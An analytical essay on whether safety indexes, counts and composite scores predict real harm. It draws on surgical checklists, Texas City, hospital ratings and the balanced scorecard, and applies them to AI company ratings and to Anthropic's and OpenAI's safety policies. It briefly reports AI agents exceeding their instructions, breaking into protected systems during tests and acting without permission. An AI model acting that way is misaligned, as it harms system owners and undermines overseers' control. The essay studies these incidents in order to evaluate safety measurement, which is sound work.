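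The leading companies have more capable agents, which are better able to break into protected systems. They also test more. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during security tests, so a company that ran no such tests couldn't have had this kind of accident. In the index, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment, and the reviewers found little or nothing there to evaluate. Some of these companies have no reported incidents, possibly only because nobody has looked for them.

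Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, before the index's cut-off, but the company disclosed them almost two months after the cut-off, so the reviewers graded it without knowing about them. If a less open company had a similar incident in April, the public may never hear of it.

These arguments defend the index but aren't evidence for it. We would see the same incidents if the index measured only size and openness, because large, open companies would still rank first and disclose the most. Explaining every incident at a leading company as a sign of good testing makes the index impossible to disprove. Supporting the index would require showing that its leaders have fewer incidents than other companies with equally capable agents, equal exposure and equally thorough searches for incidents.

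The absolute grades were a better guide to July's events than the ranking was. Anthropic and OpenAI both received only a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes monitoring and control of models inside the company. The reviewers also found that companies across the industry were paying too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release.

The leading companies aren't the only ones with agents that exceed their instructions. The reviewers noted that an agent from Alibaba, which placed sixth, acted without permission, and they credited the company with handling the incident properly. Because this incident was already in the evidence, it can't also test the grades. Major incidents are now one of the indicators, so grades in later editions will correlate with past incidents by design. Only incidents that become known after the evidence closes can test whether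 the index predicts anything.

### Near-perfect compliance in Ontario

Researchers have tested health care's activity counts against deaths, and one of the best-known results was disappointing. In 2009 the World Health Organization published a study of a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. After hospitals introduced it, complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of operations, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used such a checklist.

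Reported use was 92 per cent between April and June 2010 and never fell below 98 per cent afterwards. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. Their study covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures:

| Outcome | Before | After |
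|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Emergency department visit within 30 days of discharge | 10.44% | 10.55% |
| Length of stay | 5.11 days | 5.07 days |

The fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The true change in the odds of death could have been anything from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. Urbach and colleagues could therefore rule out an effect as large as the 43 per cent reduction that earlier studies had suggested, but not a smaller one that was still worthwhile. If the fall they observed was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the second period.

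One explanation is that the count was wrong. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and typically a coordinator in the operating room decided whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote an editorial that accompanied the study, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. If the same was true in Ontario, and full completion cuts deaths by 43 per cent while partial completion does nothing, overall deaths would fall by 0.39 × 43, or about 17 per cent. The Ontario data can't exclude a fall of that size.

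Another explanation is that the count was right and the checklist is less effective than the early studies suggested. Those studies compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group. Staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care, and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Results were similarly mixed in a later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

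People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected in Longwoods to the study's methods and conclusions, and worried that publishing it would harm patients. They knew the programme well, though they had a stake in it. Some hospitals have reported much better results. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* found that using a specialised checklist was associated with 62 per cent lower mortality. But teams may skip the checklist when a patient is already in danger, and such patients are more likely to die whether or not the team uses it.

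For a safety programme, it matters which explanation is right. If staff tick the boxes without doing the checks, the remedy is to observe some operations directly. If they do the checks and patients still die at the same rate, better counting won't help. The figure reported in Ontario, close to 100 per cent, is consistent with either explanation. Similarly, a report that every AI model had "completed a safety review" would not show whether the checks were actually done or whether they made the models safer.

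### Injury rates at Texas City

Injury counts record actual harm, which makes them look more reliable than checklist counts, but they can track the wrong kind of harm. BP had significantly improved its personal injury rate before an explosion at its Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker.

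In a statement that appeared in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken these improvements for evidence about process safety. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials from escaping, burning or exploding. Falls, cuts and similar accidents make up most of an ordinary injury rate. A company can prevent many of them with handrails and gloves, but these don't make a faulty pressure system safer. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) wrote in a summary of the panel's findings that relying on injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence".

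A safety score can improve while the risk of a serious accident grows. Suppose a refinery reduces minor injuries from 20 a year to 10, but neglected maintenance raises the annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths from explosions would rise from 0.03 to 0.15 a year. Most years would still pass without an explosion, so managers would see only the drop in injuries. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident may make people complacent.

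The injury rate also affected where inspectors went. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the federal workplace regulator had made only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. The regulator concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and the board thought this had reduced attention to rarer catastrophes, according to CBS News.

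Texas City shows that a low rate of common accidents is poor evidence about the risk of a rare one with different causes. Similarly, an AI company could halve the number of offensive answers its chatbot gives without making its agents any less likely to break into other people's computers. But Texas City is a single case, and it doesn't show that injuries and explosions are generally unrelated. A badly run company may well have too many of both.

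### Hospital scores that predicted deaths

Other measures have done better. From 2004, nearly all American acute care hospitals reported how often they gave recommended treatments, such as aspirin when a heart attack patient arrived. These are process measures, which record what staff did rather than whether the patient recovered. *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten such measures with deaths at 3,657 hospitals, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

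Werner and Bradlow compared hospitals at the 75th percentile for performance with those at the 25th. For heart attacks, 30-day mortality was 0.6 percentage points lower at the higher-performing hospitals, and one-year mortality was 1.2 points lower. The differences were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia. Werner and Bradlow called these differences small, but 12 fewer deaths within a year for every 1,000 heart attack patients would matter to most patients.

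A Harvard team under Ashish Jha studied measures from the same national programme and reported more favourable results. High performance was associated with 7 to 15 per cent lower odds of death for each of three conditions, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2007). The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the effects may be the same size but a relative figure sounds larger. If 10 per cent of patients die at the weaker hospitals, 7 to 15 per cent lower odds mean a death rate of about 9.4 to 8.6 per cent, a difference of 0.6 to 1.4 points. The score predicted outcomes but left most of the variation between hospitals unexplained.

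Hospitals that scored better on heart attack care had lower mortality, partly because of things the scores did not measure. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, used clinical trials to estimate how much difference the recorded treatments should have made to mortality. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual difference was three times as large. A hospital that reliably gives aspirin probably also has attentive nurses and good equipment, which also save lives.

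This helps a patient choosing a hospital, because the score is a sign of general quality, but it is less encouraging for a government that pays hospitals to raise their scores. If only a third of the 1.2-point difference comes from the treatments, a hospital that improves those treatments and nothing else can expect to save about 4 patients per 1,000 in the first year, not 12. A score for AI companies could likewise predict outcomes well even if raising it did little to improve them, as with the written safety plans described earlier.

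### What an adequate test would need

The hospital studies could detect small differences because they covered thousands of hospitals and measured a clear outcome, death, which official records captured whether or not a hospital wanted to publicise it. A test of AI safety scores would have to create similar conditions.

Researchers would finalise the scores and define the outcome before the period they wanted to study. For AI agents, the outcome might be unauthorised access to outside systems, with separate grades for attempts, successful entries and entries that caused damage. If researchers chose the definition after seeing the incidents, they could find one that favoured almost any company.

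They would also need a measure of exposure. The number of agent runs is a start, but a run in which the agent can reach the internet is riskier than one in which it can only edit a document. Hours of operation with internet access would be a better measure, if companies recorded them in the same way and separated tests from ordinary use. The test should include total harm as well as the rate of harm, because an agent used by millions of people may do more damage than one with few users, even if its rate is much lower.

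Differences in disclosure are harder to deal with. Outside auditors could use the same method to search a random sample of each company's activity logs. Suppose that in one sample the company's staff find 40 incidents and the auditors find 30, with 20 on both lists. The auditors found half of the incidents the staff found. If the two searches were independent, the auditors probably found about half of all the incidents too, so the true number is about 60 and the company found two thirds of them. Some incidents will be hard for anyone to spot, which would make 60 an underestimate, but this would still be fairer than comparing the number of incidents each company announces.

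Nine companies are too few to show whether better scores go with safer outcomes, and scoring the same nine every six months adds less information than the same number of scores from different companies would. A study could instead compare products or teams within companies, if scores varied at that level, or include the many smaller businesses that build agents on other companies' models. If high scorers have half the incident rate of low scorers and both groups have equal exposure, researchers would need about 68 incidents in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if incidents cluster in a few companies. Researchers could also count near misses and blocked attempts to reach these numbers, provided they have the same causes as serious incidents.

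The score should also predict safety outcomes better than simpler measures do. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that capability is an obvious measure to compare it with, and a company's size and past incidents are others. If a weighted index of 37 indicators predicts outcomes no better than last year's incident rate does, there is little reason to use it as a forecast, though people may still want it for other reasons.

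Researchers would need an experiment to learn whether raising a score makes anyone safer. A company with 40 teams running agents could introduce outside testing in ten more randomly chosen teams each quarter and compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. Urbach and colleagues noted that hospitals could have tested the surgical checklist by assigning it to groups at random, but that nobody had done so before health systems around the world adopted it.

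No such test can directly cover a catastrophe that has never happened, so researchers have to rely on precursors, meaning lesser events that lie on the way to a larger one. Texas City shows why they should choose precursors by cause rather than by how easy they are to count. An agent that gets around the limits on its internet access, unlike one that gives a rude answer, has already taken a step that a serious loss of control would probably require.

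## Which measure suits which decision?

A score that nobody has tested against incidents can still be useful, because many decisions don't depend on forecasting incidents. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology sorted the questions managers use accounting figures to answer into three kinds: whether they are doing well or badly, which problems to look into, and which way of doing a job is best. Kaplan (2010), in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, thinks their study was perhaps the first to use "scorecard" in discussing performance. A measure that helps answer one of the three questions can be useless for another. For example, an overall grade might show the director of a testing institute that the institute is doing badly, but not whether to hire more testers.

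### Planning a team's work

Managers who plan a team's work mostly need counts. Suppose an institute receives twelve requests for tests each month. Two are full evaluations that take 40 staff-days each, and ten are quick checks that take two staff-days each, for a total of 100 staff-days. If the team has 90 staff-days available each month, its backlog grows by ten staff-days a month. Turning away two quick checks would cut the number of requests by a sixth but save only four staff-days. The manager therefore needs a separate count for each type of request and an estimate of how many staff-days each type takes.

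A composite would be the wrong choice here. A productivity score that combined tests finished, papers published and staff satisfaction could stay level while the backlog of full evaluations grew, and the manager would hire too late. The activity count becomes unsuitable if the manager uses it to set bonuses, because testers would then favour quick checks.

Kaplan describes a composite that helped people with daily work. Operators at a large chemical company already had thousands of readings on quality and output, updated every few hours. Their manager added a daily income statement for the department. It helped them weigh quality against output when the two conflicted, and they went on to set records for both. Prices provide the weights in an income statement, as they do in GDP. It also makes sense to add up a safety team's workload, because staff-days can serve as the common unit.

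### Choosing between grant applicants

A funder choosing among a few finalists needs a profile of each. Suppose it can make two grants, and three applicants have overall scores of 82, 80 and 74. The first two propose nearly the same interpretability experiment, while the third wants to study how to control untrusted models. If the funder goes by the scores, it will pay for much the same result twice, because scoring each applicant separately can't show that two projects overlap. Counting each applicant's papers would be worse, since it favours established groups and topics where papers are quick to write.

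People don't give equal attention to every measure in a profile. Most of the evidence comes from the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. It keeps financial results as the final measure of a company's success and adds measures from three other perspectives: customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. General Electric had tried something similar in the 1950s, with one financial measure and seven others, including public responsibility and the balance between short-term and long-term aims. The company never built these measures into its incentives. Several of its units were later convicted of price-fixing, and their managers blamed pressure for short-term profits.

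The balanced scorecard reports several measures separately, and Kaplan's own reasoning suggests that they should stay separate. He argues that assets such as training, databases and knowledge of customers create value only in combination, so a new sales strategy may fail if one of them is missing. Adding up their scores would hide the missing asset. But companies also use the scorecard to award bonuses, which requires someone to combine the measures into a single judgement.

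Lipe and Salterio, in *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), tested how people use scorecards to judge performance. According to a summary by Taylor (2004), they gave 58 business students the scorecards of two divisions of a clothing company, with each division's strategy and its target for every measure. Some measures were common to both divisions and others were unique to one, and the researchers varied how well the divisions did on each type. Participants rated a division more highly when it did well on the common measures, but doing well on its unique measures made no similar difference. They had neglected the measures that are supposed to capture what a particular division is trying to do, which are the main reason for giving each division its own scorecard.

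Most later studies found a similar preference for common measures. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, describe their study as one of many that found this bias, and they used feedback on the importance of all the measures to counter it. However, Gagne, Hollister and Tully, in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators used both types of measure. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, also found the preference, but reversed it by explaining how particular measures were linked to a unit's strategy. Evaluators then relied more on those measures than on the common ones. Lipe and Salterio's participants had also read the strategies, so explaining the links probably matters.

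A funder comparing a training scheme with a research group could easily make the mistake of relying on the figures they have in common, such as budget, staff numbers and perhaps papers, which are the least informative. More useful measures apply to only one of them, such as the training scheme's placement rate or whether others have reproduced the research group's findings. The funder could ask each applicant which measure matters most for its project and have reviewers assess that one first.

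Reviewers may also change their criteria from one applicant to the next. In 2003 Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer published a study of a large retail bank that based bonuses on a balanced scorecard and let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. As Martin summarises it, supervisors ignored some of the measures, brought in factors that were not on the scorecard and changed the criteria from period to period. They gave financial measures the most weight, and gave no extra weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

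A profile therefore leaves the weights to whoever makes the decision, who by then can see which applicant each choice would favour. A funder can guard against favouritism by writing down its priorities before it opens the applications and recording its reasons when it departs from them. The study covers one bank, so it doesn't show that a fixed formula would have worked better there. Some discretion is also useful when a measure has plainly gone wrong.

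When a funder has several hundred similar applications, a composite is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. Reviewers can't keep hundreds of profiles in mind, and Dawes's results suggest that adding up separate marks will often beat their overall impressions. Averaging also reduces noise. If each of four marks has an independent random error of 10 points, their average has an error of 5. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) cites Dutch research on health care in which a composite was more precise than single indicators, even when it combined only a few. The funder can then compare the profiles of the 20 or so applicants who remain.

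### Putting pressure on companies

Campaigners who want companies to improve have to get people's attention first, and a composite is good at that. *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework* (Profit, Typpo and colleagues, 2010) lists easier communication, accountability and summaries of complex issues among the advantages of composites, and misleading messages and simplistic policy conclusions among the disadvantages. The usual defence is that the grade works like a headline. Someone who reads that xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index can go on to the six domain grades and then to the reviewers' comments, but few people would have started with a table of 37 indicators. McDonnell and colleagues add that people who face too many factors take mental shortcuts, so a reader of a long profile may judge a company on two or three indicators chosen for no good reason.

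Other measures would create the wrong incentives. If campaigners count signed commitments, companies have a reason to sign more. If campaigners publish only a profile, each company can advertise the row where it does best. A pass/fail standard gives a company that fails badly no credit for improving until it passes.

The defence of composites depends on the headline score being roughly right, but hospital ratings show that it often may not be. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, examined five ratings of hospitals and health services in the United States and England. Only two showed the uncertainty in their final scores. In the American government's star ratings, simulations suggest that about 30 per cent of hospitals would change their number of stars from one year to the next by chance alone, so some of the public pressure from such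 a rating falls on hospitals that were unlucky. McDonnell and colleagues report that when researchers recalculated those ratings with other reasonable methods, half of the hospitals on average got a different number of stars.

Barclay and colleagues also found problems in what the ratings included. Specialist hospitals report fewer measures than general ones, and 87 per cent of specialist hospitals had four or five stars in 2015, compared with 28 per cent of all hospitals. They may have been better, or the measures they reported may have favoured them. One American safety index originally gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery because ulcers are more common. Another scheme counted a hospital's profit margin as a sign of quality.

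Their recommendations have four parts. The designers should say who made each decision and why. They should choose measures and weights that fit the purpose of the index. They should publish the definitions and the computer code, so that others can reproduce the scores. And the underlying data should be sound, which means adjusting for how ill the patients were, covering a long enough period and avoiding arbitrary bands. An English stroke rating illustrates the problem with bands. It gives 100 points if the typical patient waits less than 30 minutes for clot-dissolving treatment, and 90 points for a wait of between 30 and 40 minutes. Two seconds can therefore cost ten points. Barclay and colleagues would give 100 points at 30 minutes, 90 at 40, and proportionate scores in between, so a wait of 37 minutes would earn

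100 − (100 − 90) × (37 − 30) / (40 − 30) = 93

The same change would help in the AI Safety Index, where OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

Some of this advice conflicts with what campaigners need. A longer reporting period makes a score more reliable, but also more out of date by the time it is published. Reporting a score as a range is honest, but the range may look useless. Barclay and colleagues concede that it is easier to call one hospital three-star and another four-star than to say that the first has between two and four stars and the second between three and five. They still think it wrong to reward or punish a hospital for a difference that may be due to chance.

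Designers have been slow to take such advice. McDonnell and colleagues reviewed 325 publications from 2000 to early 2025 that developed a health composite. Only 52 fully reported how they handled missing data, and only 64 fully reported uncertainty. Some of the others may have done the work without describing it, but readers could not tell.

### What the safeguards cost

The obvious safeguard for a count is to pair it with a measure of quality. Suppose an institute runs 300 tests in a year, and experienced outsiders check 30 of them at random and find six badly done. The best estimate of the share of bad tests is then 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 to 37 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows that most of the tests were sound and that a good many were not. At half a day each, the checks take 15 staff-days. The pairing works only if the checkers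 gain nothing from a high count, and if rushing the tests would lower the quality score.

Publishing the components and the uncertainty of an index takes less work, because its makers already have the figures. The main drawback is that the index becomes less clear. Reporting ties is one way to limit this. For example, the AI Safety Index could give Z.ai and Alibaba the same rank, since their scores are only 0.01 points apart. Barclay and colleagues see promise in web pages where readers set the weights, though they warn that a badly designed page may mislead people.

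A rater can stop good scores from hiding a serious failure by setting a minimum for each component. For example, the AI Safety Index could cap a company's overall grade at D if it has an F in any domain. In the 2026 edition this would change only Meta's grade, from D+ to D, since the five other companies with an F are already below D. But Meta could then improve in every other domain without raising its overall grade until it raised its F in existential safety. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the other domains matter when a company has no plan for controlling advanced AI.

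Outside audits are the most demanding of these safeguards because an auditor needs skilled staff, access to a company's records and permission to publish what it finds, and companies have good reasons to keep some of those records secret. But auditing is the only one of these safeguards that can detect false data. For example, publishing every component of *Doing Business* would not have revealed that staff had altered China's data.

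A stable core of indicators lets readers compare years, which was difficult with the Foundation Model Transparency Index after its 2025 changes. But fixed indicators go out of date, and companies learn what earns points. A rater could keep ten of 40 indicators unchanged for several years, revise the rest, and publish a dated list of the changes. Barclay and colleagues likewise want health systems to review every measure periodically and withdraw any that are no longer useful.

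### Why a release decision can't rest on an average

Suppose a company measures how often a model's safeguards stop four types of misuse:

| | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Harassment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| Model Y | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

X has the better average. If people attempted each type equally often and all four did the same harm, the average would be the right measure, and X would be very slightly safer. But a successful weapons attack could do far more harm than a thousand frauds, and X stops only one weapons attempt in five. Even where the harms are similar, attackers who can choose will look for the weakest point. Someone willing to use any method to hurt a company would succeed four times in five with X and one time in four with Y.

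Rankings also only compare models with one another, so the safest of nine models may still be too dangerous to release. A release decision needs an absolute standard, and the simplest is a minimum score for each danger that would justify holding a model back. With a minimum of 70 per cent, Y passes and X does not. Setting that minimum would require estimating how much harm is tolerable, which is harder than ranking models.

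Counts and profiles lead to different errors. A model that passes 48 of 50 tests may have failed the two that matter most. A profile would show both failures, but nobody would have to act on them. Managers under pressure from competitors could decide each time that the weak result is acceptable, much as the bank's supervisors decided afterwards which measures mattered.

Minimums can also fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one. If a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will fail at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The company will then want to repeat the test. But a dangerous model with a 10 per cent chance of passing a test will pass at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The rules for repeating tests therefore have to be in place beforehand. The list of minimums should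 be short. Barclay and colleagues criticise a measure of bowel cancer surgery in which a patient's care counts as a failure after any bad outcome, so that a long stay in hospital counts as much as death. A release rule that treated a missing document like a failed weapons test would make the same mistake.

Even a short list can be too strict, because some protections matter only when others are missing. For biological weapons, a company might reason that a model is safe enough if

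the model lacks the ability to help, OR (its safeguards hold AND nobody can steal it)

| | Lacks the ability | Safeguards hold | Secure against theft | Safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model Q | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model R | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

P and Q each meet one of the three conditions, so they get the same score from a count or an equally weighted average, although only P is safe enough. Requiring all three would block every model in the table. The decision depends on how the conditions relate to each other, and a company can show that only by setting out its argument.

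*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A critic can challenge a particular step in the argument, for instance by showing that the test of the model's ability was too easy. The weakness is that the company writing the argument wants it to succeed.

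### Roadmaps, risk reports and safety cases

Some companies now publish documents that partly serve this purpose without giving a score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are.

Most of the Roadmap's goals have dates. Anthropic says that they are not hard commitments but that it will grade its progress openly. Outsiders can see that it records changes to the goals in a log on its website. As of 19 October 2026, the log shows that in May the company moved a security research deadline from 15 May to 30 September. It also decided not to set a new goal on data retention after completing its first one, an internal report. In October it retired its goal on alignment (making models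 behave as intended). The remaining dated goals cover security, investigating misuse, monitoring of internal development, and policy. None is specifically about alignment, although *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, lists alignment as one of the four areas the Roadmap was to cover.

One part of Anthropic's alignment goal was to check a sample of training data against the principles the company wants its models to follow. Anthropic says it stopped running the check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught. That may be a sensible use of staff time. But the check may have found nothing new because the data was sound or because the check was weak, and the log doesn't contain enough information for outsiders to tell which.

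Anthropic also grades itself. It aimed to build an internal testing system that was better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. In October it declared this goal met, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. An automated system had beaten the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. This is a much better goal than a number of tests to run, because it sets a standard the company could have failed to reach. However, the 24 comparisons came from only eight questions and three generations of safeguards, so they are not fully independent, and Anthropic has yet to publish the detailed account it promises. Only full-time staff, the board and the company's oversight trust receive the unredacted Roadmap.

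One of Anthropic's security goals shows why a goal for planning work shouldn't also serve as a standard for release. Anthropic says that security is about "the strength of the weakest link", but its target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. The company could reach that count without fixing the weakest link. The target is a reasonable way to organise a large project, but it would be inadequate as evidence that nobody could steal a model.

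Risk Reports come closer to what a release decision needs. They cover what the models can do, how the models might cause harm, what protections are in place and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. According to the trade-press article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, they appear every three to six months. Outsiders can check whether the conclusions follow from the published evidence and whether the company's reasoning has changed since the last report, but they can't check the evidence itself, some of which Anthropic removes before publication. An external reviewer with access could, and Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent parties review the reports.

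GovAI notes that the policy also commits Anthropic to keep at least its current protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include software that screens for dangerous content, limits on who can get access, and security controls. Outsiders can test the screening by trying to get around it, but they have to take the company's word for most of the security.

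Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with developers making "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. This is close to requiring a safety case. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation on its own, because it thinks that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It also admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is, and would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make one and whether it is adequate.

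In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Outsiders can compare the document with the law, clause by clause, to see whether the company has a policy on each point, much as a yes/no index would show. They need other evidence to find out whether staff follow those policies.

A developer could also have to make a safety case before continuing a large training run. A case made only at release would miss the months in which a company tests and uses a model internally, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. But an unfinished model provides less evidence, so the case would depend more on forecasts of what further training will do. The developer could make those forecasts checkable by stating in advance which test results would make it stop training. If it published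 the forecasts with a date, outsiders could later compare them with what the model could do. Whether a bad result stopped the training would depend on who had the authority to reject the case.
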